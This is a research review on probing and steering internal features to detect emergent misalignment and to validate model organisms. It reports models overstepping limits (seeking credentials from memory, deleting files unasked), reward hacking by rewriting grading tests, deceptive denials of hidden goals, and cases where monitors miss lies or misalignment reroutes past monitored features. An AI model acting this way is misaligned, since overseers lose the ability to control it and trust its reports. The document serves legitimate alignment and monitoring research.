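A language model that reads the transcript was the best detector overall on Liars' Bench, but it couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because a denial looks the same in the transcript whether or not the model being tested knows the answer.

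A judge does much better when it can also read the model's written reasoning. On Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie, such a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. The comparison favors the judge because the team kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that didn't write down its real reasons would be harder to catch this way.

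When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for sabotage by AI agents, they withheld the agents' reasoning from the text monitors. The earlier reasoning was also absent from the context when the probes ran on two of the three model families, but it stayed in the context for Kimi K3. The best probe scored slightly higher than the best text monitor, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.977 in one set of tasks and 0.980 and 0.976 in another. The gap was larger at a strict threshold that flagged only 1 percent of harmless steps. There, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor did.

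Probes have the clearest advantage over text in detecting hidden beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional company and to deny doing so. Another model made the same denial truthfully, and a probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, even without the written reasoning. With free-tier customers, the first model had no such goal in practice, and the probe flagged only 2 percent of its denials.

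## Whether changing a feature changes the behavior

A probe can detect lies very well by reading something that accompanies them but doesn't cause them. If a feature does cause a behavior, changing the feature must change the behavior. Researchers have changed the behavior of many models by steering them along internal features, but this doesn't show that the behavior normally depends on those features, because steering can produce a behavior that usually has a different cause.

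### Sufficiency and necessity

According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that mediates a behavior should be both sufficient for it, which is tested by adding the direction, and necessary for it, which is tested by projecting the direction out. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) adds that comparable random features should not have the same effect. It also says that "sufficient" and "necessary" describe the results of particular interventions on one trained model and don't have their strict logical meaning.

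Suppose a model could become misaligned through feature A, feature B or both. The two tests would then give these results:

| How the misaligned model works | Add A to the ordinary model | Remove A from the misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| It uses only A | Misaligned | Aligned |
| It uses only B, though A would also work | Misaligned | Still misaligned |
| It uses both, and either is enough | Misaligned | Still misaligned |
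| It uses both, and needs both | Still aligned | Aligned |

Steering alone can't distinguish the first three cases, and in the fourth it would miss a feature the behavior needs. Removing A can't distinguish the second case from the third, but checking whether A is active in the misaligned model would help.

Changing a feature often changes the behavior only partly. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a certain direction reliably changes the language a model writes in, but that removing it doesn't completely erase the original language. The paper concludes that the direction is a compact and useful part of a broader representation. Misalignment directions look similar, since Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt both found plenty of misalignment left after projecting such directions out of models that had finished training.

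The result of a removal test also depends on which model the direction came from. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and, separately, on insecure code. In the medical model, projecting out its own misalignment direction reduced misalignment, but projecting out the insecure-code model's direction increased it. The same procedure produced both directions, but they were practically unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04.

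### Features that read and features that steer

People usually choose SAE latents for steering by looking at the text that activates them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show why this often fails. They gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the words that activate a latent match the words its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to produce the promoted words.

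Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. One latent responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no effect until the model began repeating "school", as if finishing "primary school". Another had an input score of zero but could steer the model into writing fluently about hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering work two to three times as well.

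These scores suit topics that have their own vocabulary, which malice lacks. Latents in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues found their persona latents, also tended to score low on both measures. So the study gives good reason to distrust labels based on activating text, but its output score may miss the latents that control misalignment.

Directions found with labeled examples can also separate cases well but steer the model poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases reached only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, which separated the cases less well, reached 0.530.

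A feature can track the stated level of a trait without influencing the trait. If a prompt sets a character's anxiety to 0.9, a feature that encodes the number will track the setting closely. Amplifying that feature may change only how the model represents the number.

### When a latent never fires

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies the gap in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into eight numbers, and 22 of the features survive. Bal trained SAEs on those numbers, matched each surviving feature with the latent whose direction was most similar, and then set that latent to zero to see whether the feature disappeared.

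The abstract's claim that up to 77 percent of the recovered features had no causal effect when tested this way is misleading. The figure comes from 17 of 22 matches in an SAE that Bal had deliberately made poor, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as similar enough to count as recovered. In a more carefully controlled rerun, the poor SAE recovered 18 features, and 3 of their latents (17 percent) had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, the figure was 2 of 22 (9 percent). Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small, where one of seven recovered features had no effect.

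The two latents that failed in the good SAE pointed almost exactly along their features' axes, with cosine similarities above 0.999, but never became active when those features were present. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along the same axis. An SAE latent can't be negative, so each latent responded to one feature of its pair and stayed at zero for the other. Setting the latent to zero therefore didn't affect the second feature, but pushing the activations backward along the latent's direction switched that feature on, with very little effect on anything else.

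So a latent that is useless for monitoring a feature can still be excellent for steering it. Nobody knows how often real models store important properties in opposite pairs, but honesty and dishonesty would be an obvious pair to check.

### An unsafe-code feature with two effects

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature with more complicated effects. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. An SAE latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active at various points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

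The model searched less whether this latent was suppressed or amplified, so the latent didn't simply drive the search or simply restrain the model. Suppressing it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means without considering the search. Amplifying it reduced searching because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misaligned actions more common, until stronger amplification led to refusals.

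Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so that a small push makes the action more salient, while a larger one triggers something like guilt and leads to refusal. The latent's direction gives this some support. The ten emotion vectors most similar to it all represent unpleasant, agitated states such as disgust and rage, though the similarity is weak (a cosine of 0.13 for the top three).

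An experimenter who steered the latent in only one direction could have misread it, either as a safety feature after amplifying it or as a cause of the misbehavior after suppressing it. Steering in both directions, at several strengths, takes little extra work and helps prevent this mistake.

Vectors related to evaluation awareness are a better example of features that restrain a model. Anthropic built three of them from prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them made an early version of the model somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

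The system card also reports that steering the model toward positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The positive-emotion vectors were more active than usual before destructive actions even in transcripts without steering. That makes it more likely that they contribute to the behavior in normal use, although some other state could still cause both the vector activity and the destructive actions.

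### How BLOCK-EM selects its latents

BLOCK-EM, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is the most thorough attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by controlling specific latents. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice and then compared it with the original:

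1. They ran both models on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had used, and kept the 250 latents whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
2. They steered the ordinary model along each latent in the direction of the change, to see whether it became misaligned. They also steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction, to see whether it improved. About 80 latents with the largest combined effect went through to the next step.
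3. They varied the steering strength for each of these latents, allowed at most 10 percent of answers to be incoherent, and selected the final 20.

A latent's score adds how much it raises misalignment in the ordinary model to how much it lowers misalignment in the misaligned model, so a latent can be selected for either effect. For example, if a latent raises misalignment in the ordinary model from 0 to 10 percent and lowers it in the misaligned model from 40 to 26 percent, its score is 10 + 14 = 24 points, which is also the average for the selected latents. For the main set, Ustaomeroglu and Qu required both effects, then ranked the latents by how well they repaired misalignment.

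This is a better filter than steering in one direction, though repair by steering is still weaker evidence than projecting a latent out.

### A penalty that applies in one direction

The team then fine-tuned the original model again, with a penalty for moving the selected latents toward misalignment. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original model that reads the same text. The set $K^+$ contains latents that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty is

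$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\right],$$

where the average is over the tokens of the training answers. The full training objective is $L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}}$, where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

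Here is an example with invented activations for one token and $\lambda = 13{,}000$:

| Latent | Original model | Model in training | Penalty times $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with misalignment | 0.50 | 0.52 | $0.02^2 \times 13{,}000 = 5.2$ |
| Rises with misalignment | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Falls with misalignment | 0.30 | 0.29 | $0.01^2 \times 13{,}000 = 1.3$ |
| Falls with misalignment | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |

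This setting heavily penalizes even small movements toward misalignment but does not penalize movements away from it. The model can also change all its other latents freely, so it still has many ways to learn the training task.

### A 93 percent reduction

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice produced a misalignment rate of 40 percent on 29 prompts that were not used to select the latents. The rate fell to 21 percent with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8 percent with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but 12 percent of answers were incoherent at the higher value.

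Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the same 20 latents while training models on six kinds of bad data outside finance, including health advice, legal advice and vulnerable code. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14 percent relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

Performance here means giving bad advice of the kind in the training data, so the penalty separated the narrow behavior from the broad one, which Nadaf's projection during training had not done. The separation is good evidence that the penalty is selective, though the team's quality checks covered only coherence and refusals outside the training task. A set of 42 latents seemed to work even better, but the paper gives conflicting figures for it.

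The controls are also fairly convincing. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. The penalty worked less well when the team shuffled which latents it kept from rising and which it kept from falling.

Misalignment dropped sharply once the set of penalized latents grew from 10 to about 13. Penalizing the three added latents alone had only a weak effect, so the drop seems to depend on covering enough latents at once. The number of components a researcher counts therefore depends on the test. A single latent can switch misalignment on, but keeping fine-tuning from producing it requires penalizing more than ten.

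### Misalignment returns with longer training

All these results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the selected latents had not risen again. Training seems to have produced the misalignment in some other way, which may also have happened when Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait vector.

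Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents' meanings might have drifted during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the intended signal. The layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misalignment without the blocked signal. Or the model might have used other features at layer 20 or earlier.

To test the second explanation, they froze all the layers after layer 20, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes in the later layers, though such changes may contribute. In single-pass training, freezing those layers had allowed the penalty to cut misalignment from 38 to 3 percent with little loss of coherence.

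They also copied activations from the original model into the misaligned one. Replacing the state at layer 20 for every newly generated token brought misalignment to zero, with no incoherent answers and only 2 percent refusals. This is close to replacing the first 20 layers with the original ones, so it is good evidence that the retrained later layers can't produce the misalignment by themselves, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

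The team searched for latents again in the model whose misalignment had returned and found 20 at layer 20. Their average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. When the team penalized an expanded set of 100 latents from both searches, misalignment stayed consistently lower during long training but still returned to some extent. Larger sets usually worked better, so some of the improvement may come from size alone. A control with 100 latents from the first search would show how much the newly found ones matter.

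The evidence against drift is weaker. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well after long training, but good reconstruction doesn't prove that each latent has the same effect as before. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, though that was a much larger change to the model than BLOCK-EM's fine-tuning.

BLOCK-EM's model could also have kept using some of the original directions without increasing the penalty. The penalty holds down a latent's reading, but steering uses the latent's direction, and activations can move along that direction without changing the reading. Suppose a latent reads the first coordinate of the activations minus the second, and its steering direction is $(1, 0)$. If training moves the activations from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, they move by 2 along the steering direction, but the reading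 stays at 0. Measuring the activations along the original directions after long training would test whether this happened.

### Were the latents ever the cause?

The return of misalignment is consistent with the original latents having been a cause, because the model could have become misaligned again by other means. If the latents had only been markers, suppressing them should have left misalignment about as high as before from the start, as penalizing random latents did. Instead, misalignment fell by 93 percent while the model kept learning to give bad advice.

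The result rules out the stronger claim that a model cannot become misaligned without these particular latents. They were nearly necessary for misalignment after one pass of fine-tuning on narrow data, but unnecessary after longer training. Anyone who claims that a feature is necessary should therefore specify how much training the model had.

Some of the alternative latents probably existed before fine-tuning, because the second search, like the first, favored latents that could induce misalignment in the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues had already found several persona latents with this ability in GPT-4o. Penalizing the strongest ones may have made weaker ones the easiest for training to use, rather than causing it to build a substitute.

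This leaves open whether the two sets of latents are separate routes to misalignment or parts of one larger structure. Researchers could help settle this by projecting the 20 original latents, and separately the 20 new ones, out of both a normally misaligned model and one whose misalignment had returned. If each set mattered only in its own model, the new latents would be a substitute for the original ones. If removing the new set also repaired the normally misaligned model, the original 20 were probably only part of what produced that model's misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured repair by steering one latent at a time, which can't distinguish these possibilities.

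Rerouting creates a more immediate problem for anyone who wants to monitor the same features. After two passes of training, nearly a third of the model's answers were misaligned, but the latents that had once indicated misalignment showed almost no sign of it. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for deception and unsafe behavior and sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but it never used the features' activations as a direct training signal.

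## Whether internal features can validate a model organism

Two models can give similar bad answers through at least partly different internal mechanisms, as the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM suggests. This is a problem for model organisms, because researchers often plant a behavior in one model to learn about others that might develop it on their own. A fix that works on the organism may not work on a model that misbehaves through a different mechanism.

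A stricter standard would reduce this risk. An organism would count as a valid model of real misalignment only if the two shared both the bad behavior and an internal mechanism, such as a direction that drives the behavior in both.

Some research doesn't need to meet this standard. The essay *on model organisms 1* distinguishes testing what an intervention does to a model from studying a model with some property to draw conclusions about other models. Betley and colleagues' finding about insecure code only has to be true of the models they trained. But anyone who uses those models to test a monitor for future systems assumes those systems will be similar inside.

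### From whole illnesses to parts of them

Psychiatrists had the same problem with animals. According to van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, some researchers in the mid-twentieth century wanted an animal that reproduced a whole psychiatric syndrome. They separated infant monkeys from their mothers, for example, and saw protest followed by despair, much as in separated children. Researchers now usually judge such models by three criteria that Paul Willner set out in 1984. Each has a rough equivalent for AI:

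| Validity | Animal model of depression | Model organism of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Drugs that help patients help the animal, and useless drugs do not | Safety methods that work on the organism also work on naturally misaligned models, and the rest fail on both |
| Face | The animal's symptoms resemble depression and include nothing that patients lack | The organism misbehaves in similar ways and has no oddities of its own |
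| Construct | A similar process, with a similar cause, produces the symptoms | A similar internal mechanism, with a similar origin, produces the misbehavior |

A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Dogs that received electric shocks they couldn't escape later put up with shocks they could have escaped. Antidepressants reversed this "learned helplessness" and ineffective drugs did not, so it had good predictive validity as a model of depression. But helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders, so it was less convincing as a model of depression specifically.

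Judging an animal by its resemblance to a diagnosis became harder to defend as confidence in the diagnoses fell. Two people can meet the criteria for depression without sharing a symptom, so it is unclear what a depressed mouse should look like. In the 2000s, Gould and Gottesman argued for modeling single endophenotypes instead, because they are easier to define and measure and have closer counterparts in animals. For example, a researcher studying obsessive-compulsive disorder might look at an impaired ability to stop an action, which can be measured in both people and animals.

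A diagnosis of misalignment has a similar weakness. In many of the model pairs that Domingues and colleagues compared, the two models had the same misalignment rate but misbehaved in different ways. An internal feature might be a better target than the diagnosis, as endophenotypes were supposed to be in psychiatry.

The objections carry over too. An animal that can't stop an action doesn't have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Gould and Gottesman accepted that their models might look little like the full illness. They expected geneticists to find the causes of endophenotypes fairly soon, which would have shown whether the animal and the patient had the same problem for the same reason. That expectation depended on endophenotypes being genetically simpler, but most turned out to involve a great many variants. Van den Berg concludes that the approach has yet to prove fruitful.

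### Traces of the training data

Before comparing a model organism with anything else, researchers need to know which of its internal features come from the misalignment and which from how they built it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 organisms. Six had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, and most of the others had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

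The team ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over the passages. They then converted this average difference into the words the model associates with it. Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data.

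Steering with the difference was just as revealing. When the team steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. This trace reflects the subject of the training data at least as much as the misalignment, so finding it in two organisms might show only that both were trained on text about investing.

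Given these internal results and at most five exchanges with the models, GPT-5, acting as an investigator, identified the broad training objective for 91 percent of organisms. Without the internal results, it did so for 39 percent, even with fifty exchanges.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The team therefore considers the traces in the organisms "artificially strong compared to realistic post-training scenarios" and suspects overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning slightly toward baking. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned activation $h^{\text{ft}}$ to the original model's value along the difference direction $\hat\delta$ and left the rest alone:

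$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} - \left[(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) \cdot \hat\delta\right]\hat\delta.$$

In models trained on false facts, this worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data, so the bias had been useful there. In two of the three base models tested, it improved predictions of unrelated text, as one would expect if the bias were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in fine-tuning that resetting almost any direction did some harm.

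### Same behavior, different readability

If the training method leaves traces this strong, two organisms with the same behavior might differ considerably inside. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 organisms built from two models of about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: believing false claims about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

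The team planted each quirk with seven training methods. Some used example conversations or synthetic documents, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method added the quirk to the DPO data from the model's original chat training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The team also trained 96 "distilled" models, which learned a quirk from the answers of another model that either had the quirk or was instructed to show it.

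They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to uncover the quirk with four methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between the organism and its original model.
- The logit lens turns activations directly into likely words.
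- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers.

Readability varied widely even though the behavior was matched. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained organisms, 16.3 percent in models distilled from them, and 10.8 percent in organisms made with the realistic method. The realistic method also scored lowest or second lowest for steering. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the reading method. The distilled models may have scored lower because they learn from a model's ordinary-looking answers, whereas the usual training data have an unnatural style that is easy to pick up.

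Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little valid signal, so the team left them out of the main results. This is discouraging for validating model organisms with SAE latents, although the billion-parameter models tested, which favor Italian food, are very different from misaligned models. In an earlier auditing exercise, teams did uncover a model organism's hidden goal by looking at which SAE latents were active.

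These results make readability a poor test of validity. A clear feature in an organism may come from its training method, and if a naturally misaligned model seems to lack that feature, the reading method may have missed it. The results don't prove that the quirk works differently in each organism, because the same mechanism could be easy to read in one and hard to read in another.

### What makes an organism good

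Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, suggest judging model organisms by more than how often they show the planted behavior. A good organism should show the behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's knowledge and chat ability. Its written reasoning should be hard to distinguish from the original's, and its activations should not reveal the training objective in the way Minder and colleagues found.

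Nineteen of the *Lottery* organisms differed a lot on these measures. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), had kept more of their chat ability (0.61), or had more natural reasoning (0.58). So the less damaged organisms were easier to read, whereas one might expect the opposite if readability came only from crude training.

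The pattern was less consistent in a new set of 163 organisms with planted medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49) and less of the gender bias in models with better chat ability (−0.40). An organism's quality seems to be related to its readability, but the direction of the relationship depends on the behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal.

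The three teams disagree about the obvious remedy, which is to mix unrelated data into the training:

- Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible. One unrelated passage for every ten training examples reduced the traces substantially, though one model also learned its false facts less well.
- Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both kinds of data. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing lowered readability twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.
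- Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against it. Adding chat data made the organism's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six of their comparisons, partly because the model picked up the new data's formatting.

The last result may not be a real conflict, because the medical organisms had almost no readable traces for mixing to remove. Wang, Bau and Wallace prefer to move the organism's weights part of the way back toward the original model's after training: $W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$. In one age-biased model, the bias was about as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as $q$ fell.

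Under all these measures, "natural" means close to the original model. This is a sensible way to catch accidental damage, but an organism can be close to the original model without resembling a naturally misaligned one. A model that learned to cheat during long reinforcement learning might have changed a great deal in its skills and style, and an organism that stayed close to its starting point would then be less like that model.

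Some of the damage to model organisms is hard to defend on any definition. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 research note, examined organisms whose training documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2 percent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt. The note also found that most organisms had less consistent preferences than their original models.

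Commenters disagreed about how much of this matters. A developer of AuditBench, the collection that includes these organisms, explained that its team had trained them without written reasoning and in a special format, which probably accounts for some broken reasoning in the results. Another commenter thought the problems were relevant to auditing exercises but not to emergent misalignment.

Inconsistency could matter for emergent misalignment too. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same open-ended questions and checked whether the answers could all be true of one speaker. Frontier models did well, while narrowly fine-tuned organisms often contradicted themselves. A misalignment rate of 30 percent is consistent with either a stable bad goal that the model sometimes reveals or answers that vary with weak cues in the prompt. If a naturally misaligned model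 has a stable goal and the organism doesn't, their internal mechanisms probably differ in an important way.

### Organisms that may not be lying

This problem is more serious for deception, because a lying organism should hold the belief that it denies, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that existing ones do. The beliefs may still exist, but for several families of organisms, the original developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The developers of one family remarked that their models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

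A better check is whether the belief affects answers to questions that aren't about it. For example, a translator putting "I was very pleased" into French will write "contente" if they think the speaker is a woman and "content" if not. Cooney and colleagues used such questions to test models trained to conceal the user's gender. An older model that supposedly believed the user was female still assumed a man 23 percent of the time. Their own models, which reason in writing, showed the intended belief in 60 percent of cases when built on one base model and 78 percent when built on another.

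Even this check is circular, as they acknowledge. Researchers must detect a model's hidden belief before they can confirm that it is lying, so they can test lie detectors only on lies that some method already detects. The test therefore excludes lies that leave no sign in the model's written reasoning, other answers or activations.

### Why comparing an organism with its base model is circular

Using internal features for validation can be circular in a similar way. Researchers usually find a feature by comparing an organism with the model it was fine-tuned from, so the feature reflects what the fine-tuning did. If they then cite that feature as evidence that the organism is realistic, they are using the organism to validate itself.

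Finding the feature in a second organism helps less than it seems to. Suppose the change in a model has two parts, one along a misalignment axis and one along an axis for everything else the training method does, such as its subject and format. In this invented example, the cosine similarity shows how closely each model's change matches the organism's:

| Model | Misalignment | Training method | Similarity to the organism |
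|---|---|---|---|
| The organism | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Second organism, same method | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Harmless model, same method | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Naturally misaligned model | 3 | 0 | 0.60 |

The naturally misaligned model is exactly as misaligned as the model organism, but it resembles the organism less than the harmless model does. Models trained on different bad advice share attention heads and subspaces, which may be important, but all of those models are organisms, and most had similar training.

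Mouse researchers made a comparable mistake in the 1990s, when they switched off single genes and compared the altered mice with ordinary ones. In 1996, Robert Gerlai pointed out that some of the differences might come from the inbred strains used to produce the altered mice instead of from the missing gene. The remedy in both fields is a control that went through the same procedure without the change of interest.

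### A test that avoids the circle

The test has to start from the natural case and fix the feature before anyone looks for it in the organism. It could go as follows:

1. Train a model on tasks where cheating happens to pay, without examples of cheating or instructions to cheat, until it becomes misaligned. Train a control in the same way with the loopholes closed.
2. Compare these two models to find a candidate feature. Write down its direction or subspace, its layer, the strength of the intervention and the expected result.
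3. Project the feature out of new training runs of the misaligned model, and add it to the control. Continue only if misalignment falls in one and rises in the other.
4. Build an organism from the same original model by planting the misalignment, along with a harmless control that has similar data.
5. Apply exactly the same interventions to the organism and its control, without searching again.

Using new training runs in the third step guards against the winner's curse. Both lines of models need the same parent model because a direction in one architecture has no obvious counterpart in another. This requirement is a serious restriction if the natural misalignment of interest occurs in a company's private model and the model organisms are small public models.

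The size of the effect matters as well as its presence. Suppose removing the feature cuts misaligned answers from 20 to 5 percent in the natural case and from 40 to 30 percent in the model organism. This removes three-quarters of the misalignment in the natural case but only a quarter in the organism, so the organism would be misaligned mostly for other reasons. If removing the feature didn't reduce misaligned answers in the organism, the result would be harder to interpret, since the organism might use the feature and also have a backup mechanism that produces the same behavior.

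Two further controls would guard against a misleading success. The first, used by Al Zami and colleagues, is to have both the fine-tuned model and its base model read the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If a feature identifies bad answers equally well in the base model, it is probably responding to the text. The second is to try the interventions on an ordinary model instructed to play a villain, because any model about to write something nasty may need some of the same features to write it. If intervening on a feature works equally well in this model, that feature would do little to explain why the other two models misbehave.

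### Studies that come close

Reinforcement learning is the best available source of natural cases, because models sometimes learn to cheat for a high reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gave two small models coding problems and permission to edit the tests that graded them, without suggesting that they do so. Early on, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own code failed the new versions. They went back to honest attempts, earned little reward from the harder problems, and after about 25 training steps returned to cheating, now with tests that only printed a message and passed.

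The team derived its directions without using any cheating models. It wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation), all on subjects other than coding, and subtracted average activations to get each direction. The directions hardly changed during training. The shortcut direction distinguished cheating attempts from others with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality. The deception direction tracked cheating less closely, so these models seem to represent rewriting a test more as a shortcut than as deception.

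This avoids much of the circularity, but the causal evidence is less clear. Wu and Tang's most successful intervention lowered the reward for attempts that scored high on the shortcut direction. This would work just as well if the direction only tracked cheating without causing it, because the method only has to detect cheating. Projecting the direction out while the model wrote its answers is closer to a test of whether cheating depends on the direction, and it suppressed cheating less reliably. The study also did not compare these models with an organism that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat.

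Other work could supply what is missing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass by exiting early or copying the expected answers. It used a patched version of the same environment as a control and repeated each condition four or five times. But the system prompt hinted at the loopholes, so the cheating was partly planted. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in open-weight models through reinforcement learning, even with rewards that seem harmless. Those models would be good examples of natural misalignment to use in the test.

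Cheating and broad misalignment need separate tests, though. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), an organism trained on examples of reward hacking scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model, but its misalignment rate never rose above 1.4 percent. The toxic persona latent was more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. This hints at a link between the two behaviors, but researchers had deliberately induced that cheating too.

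### A shared feature need not be simple

This test does not require a single direction. A subspace of twenty directions, or a score that combines a hundred latents, could validate an organism if it had the same effect in both models. Similarly, some animal researchers broke complicated behavior into parts because the parts were easier to study, without claiming that each part had a simple biological basis.

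Complicated features need stricter controls, such as removing twenty other directions that are just as active. Researchers who can choose among many combinations are also more likely to find one that matches by luck, so fixing the choice in advance matters more.

If an organism passed, researchers could reasonably use it to develop monitors that read the shared feature and interventions that act on it. They would learn less from it about how the feature arises in practice, since training on a few thousand examples of bad advice is very different from months of training on mixed rewards. The match would also be limited to the mechanism they tested. Two models could share a persona direction even if only one conceals its behavior or pursues a goal across many conversations.

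How closely a model organism must resemble a naturally misaligned model depends on what it is used for. Arcadia Alignment points out that someone testing a safety method may prefer an unusually severe organism, because a method that works on it will probably work on milder cases. That inference is safe only if the severe case is hard for the same reasons as the milder ones. Willner's predictive criterion is a more direct check. Researchers could apply ten safety methods to an organism and a naturally misaligned model, and see whether the methods that fail on one also fail on the other. They would still need a naturally misaligned model, but they wouldn't have to agree on which internal features matter.
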